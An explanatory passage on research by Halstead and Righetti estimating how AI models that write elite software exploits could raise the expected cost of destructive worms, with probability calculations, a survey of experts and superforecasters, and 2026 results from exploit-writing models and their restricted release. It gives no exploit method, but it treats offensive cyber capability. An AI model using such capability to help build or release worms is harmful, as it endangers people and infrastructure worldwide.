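Combining the last column gives a 4.2 percent chance of at least one attack in a year. If an attack did $40 billion in damage, which is near the middle of the $10 billion to $150 billion range on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss would be $1.7 billion a year.

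Suppose AI lets a quarter of individual professionals write elite exploits but doesn't help them with anything else. Their chance of an attack rises to 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 percent. The overall chance rises to 5.8 percent and the expected loss to $2.3 billion. If AI also does the rest of the work for them, the 0.08 becomes 1, the overall chance rises to 25 percent, and the expected loss rises to $9.8 billion.

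The added loss in this example is therefore $0.6 billion to $8 billion a year, depending on whether the AI can also write the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti simulated the full range of each estimate and report an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. They expect an AI that can write elite exploits to be good at the other programming too, which makes the upper part of that range more likely.

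The formula probably understates the effect on large groups, because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable. If a quarter of professional hackers can write the exploit, the formula gives a 25 percent chance that all of them can. But if ten willing hackers each had an independent 25 percent chance, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

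### What the survey found

They also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates.

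The survey asked about 2026 under two conditions. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a hypothetical study at the end of 2025 had found that an AI model let 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
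|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected loss from all destructive worms, no AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples in both groups' forecasts. Expected losses rise about 4.5-fold in the experts' forecasts and 3.3-fold in the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti summarise the overall increase as two- to fivefold.

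The ratios are more believable than the dollar amounts. An expected loss of $10 billion to $15 billion a year without any AI progress is more than ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find it implausible. The estimate is so high partly because few people can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss.

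The second wave showed how much the groups disagreed about willingness. The last row below is the product of each group's median estimates of capability and willingness, assuming no AI progress, calculated as before.

| At least one willing in a year | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
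| States such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Implied chance of an attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the ninefold difference in the last row comes from different estimates of attackers' willingness. The experts were much more worried about the most capable states, and the superforecasters about criminals. The experts' figure of 38 percent a year is hard to reconcile with the record. At that rate, the probability of seeing attacks in no more than one of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would be about one in 300. The record counts only attacks that cost at least $1 billion, so smaller worms could explain some of the gap, but the authors' low estimates fit the past much better.

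However, the past may not be a good guide to how willing attackers will be to release a worm. Criminals who have never had an elite exploit haven't had to decide whether to use one in a worm. War could also change how willing states are, since Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine.

With so few experts, one or two different answers could move a median a long way. Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the research. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can score most of the forecasts because they depend on a hypothetical study. The survey is useful for showing that informed people expect elite exploits to make a large difference, but much less so for choosing between an expected loss of $5 billion and one of $50 billion.

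### What the models of 2026 changed

Respondents to the first wave also estimated when AI would reach the capability in the survey. Halstead and Righetti give median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in their summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later chapter. Both pairs of dates now look conservative, as they note.

At the time of the survey, AI models were already good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 from the same flaws. In another test, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

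None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed passed all their tests for an elite exploit. The closest one needed no action by the user and gave full control, but the system it attacked had too few users to qualify. These results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the survey asked about moderately skilled individuals.

Access has been the other obstacle for attackers. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. It released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public, then suspended it in June after a US export-control directive. Fable models have since returned to public use. The survey's condition was a model that anyone could download and run without safeguards, and Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model released that way would meet their standard.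 The increase in risk would then depend partly on how many flaws the vetted organisations had fixed since getting Mythos in April 2026.
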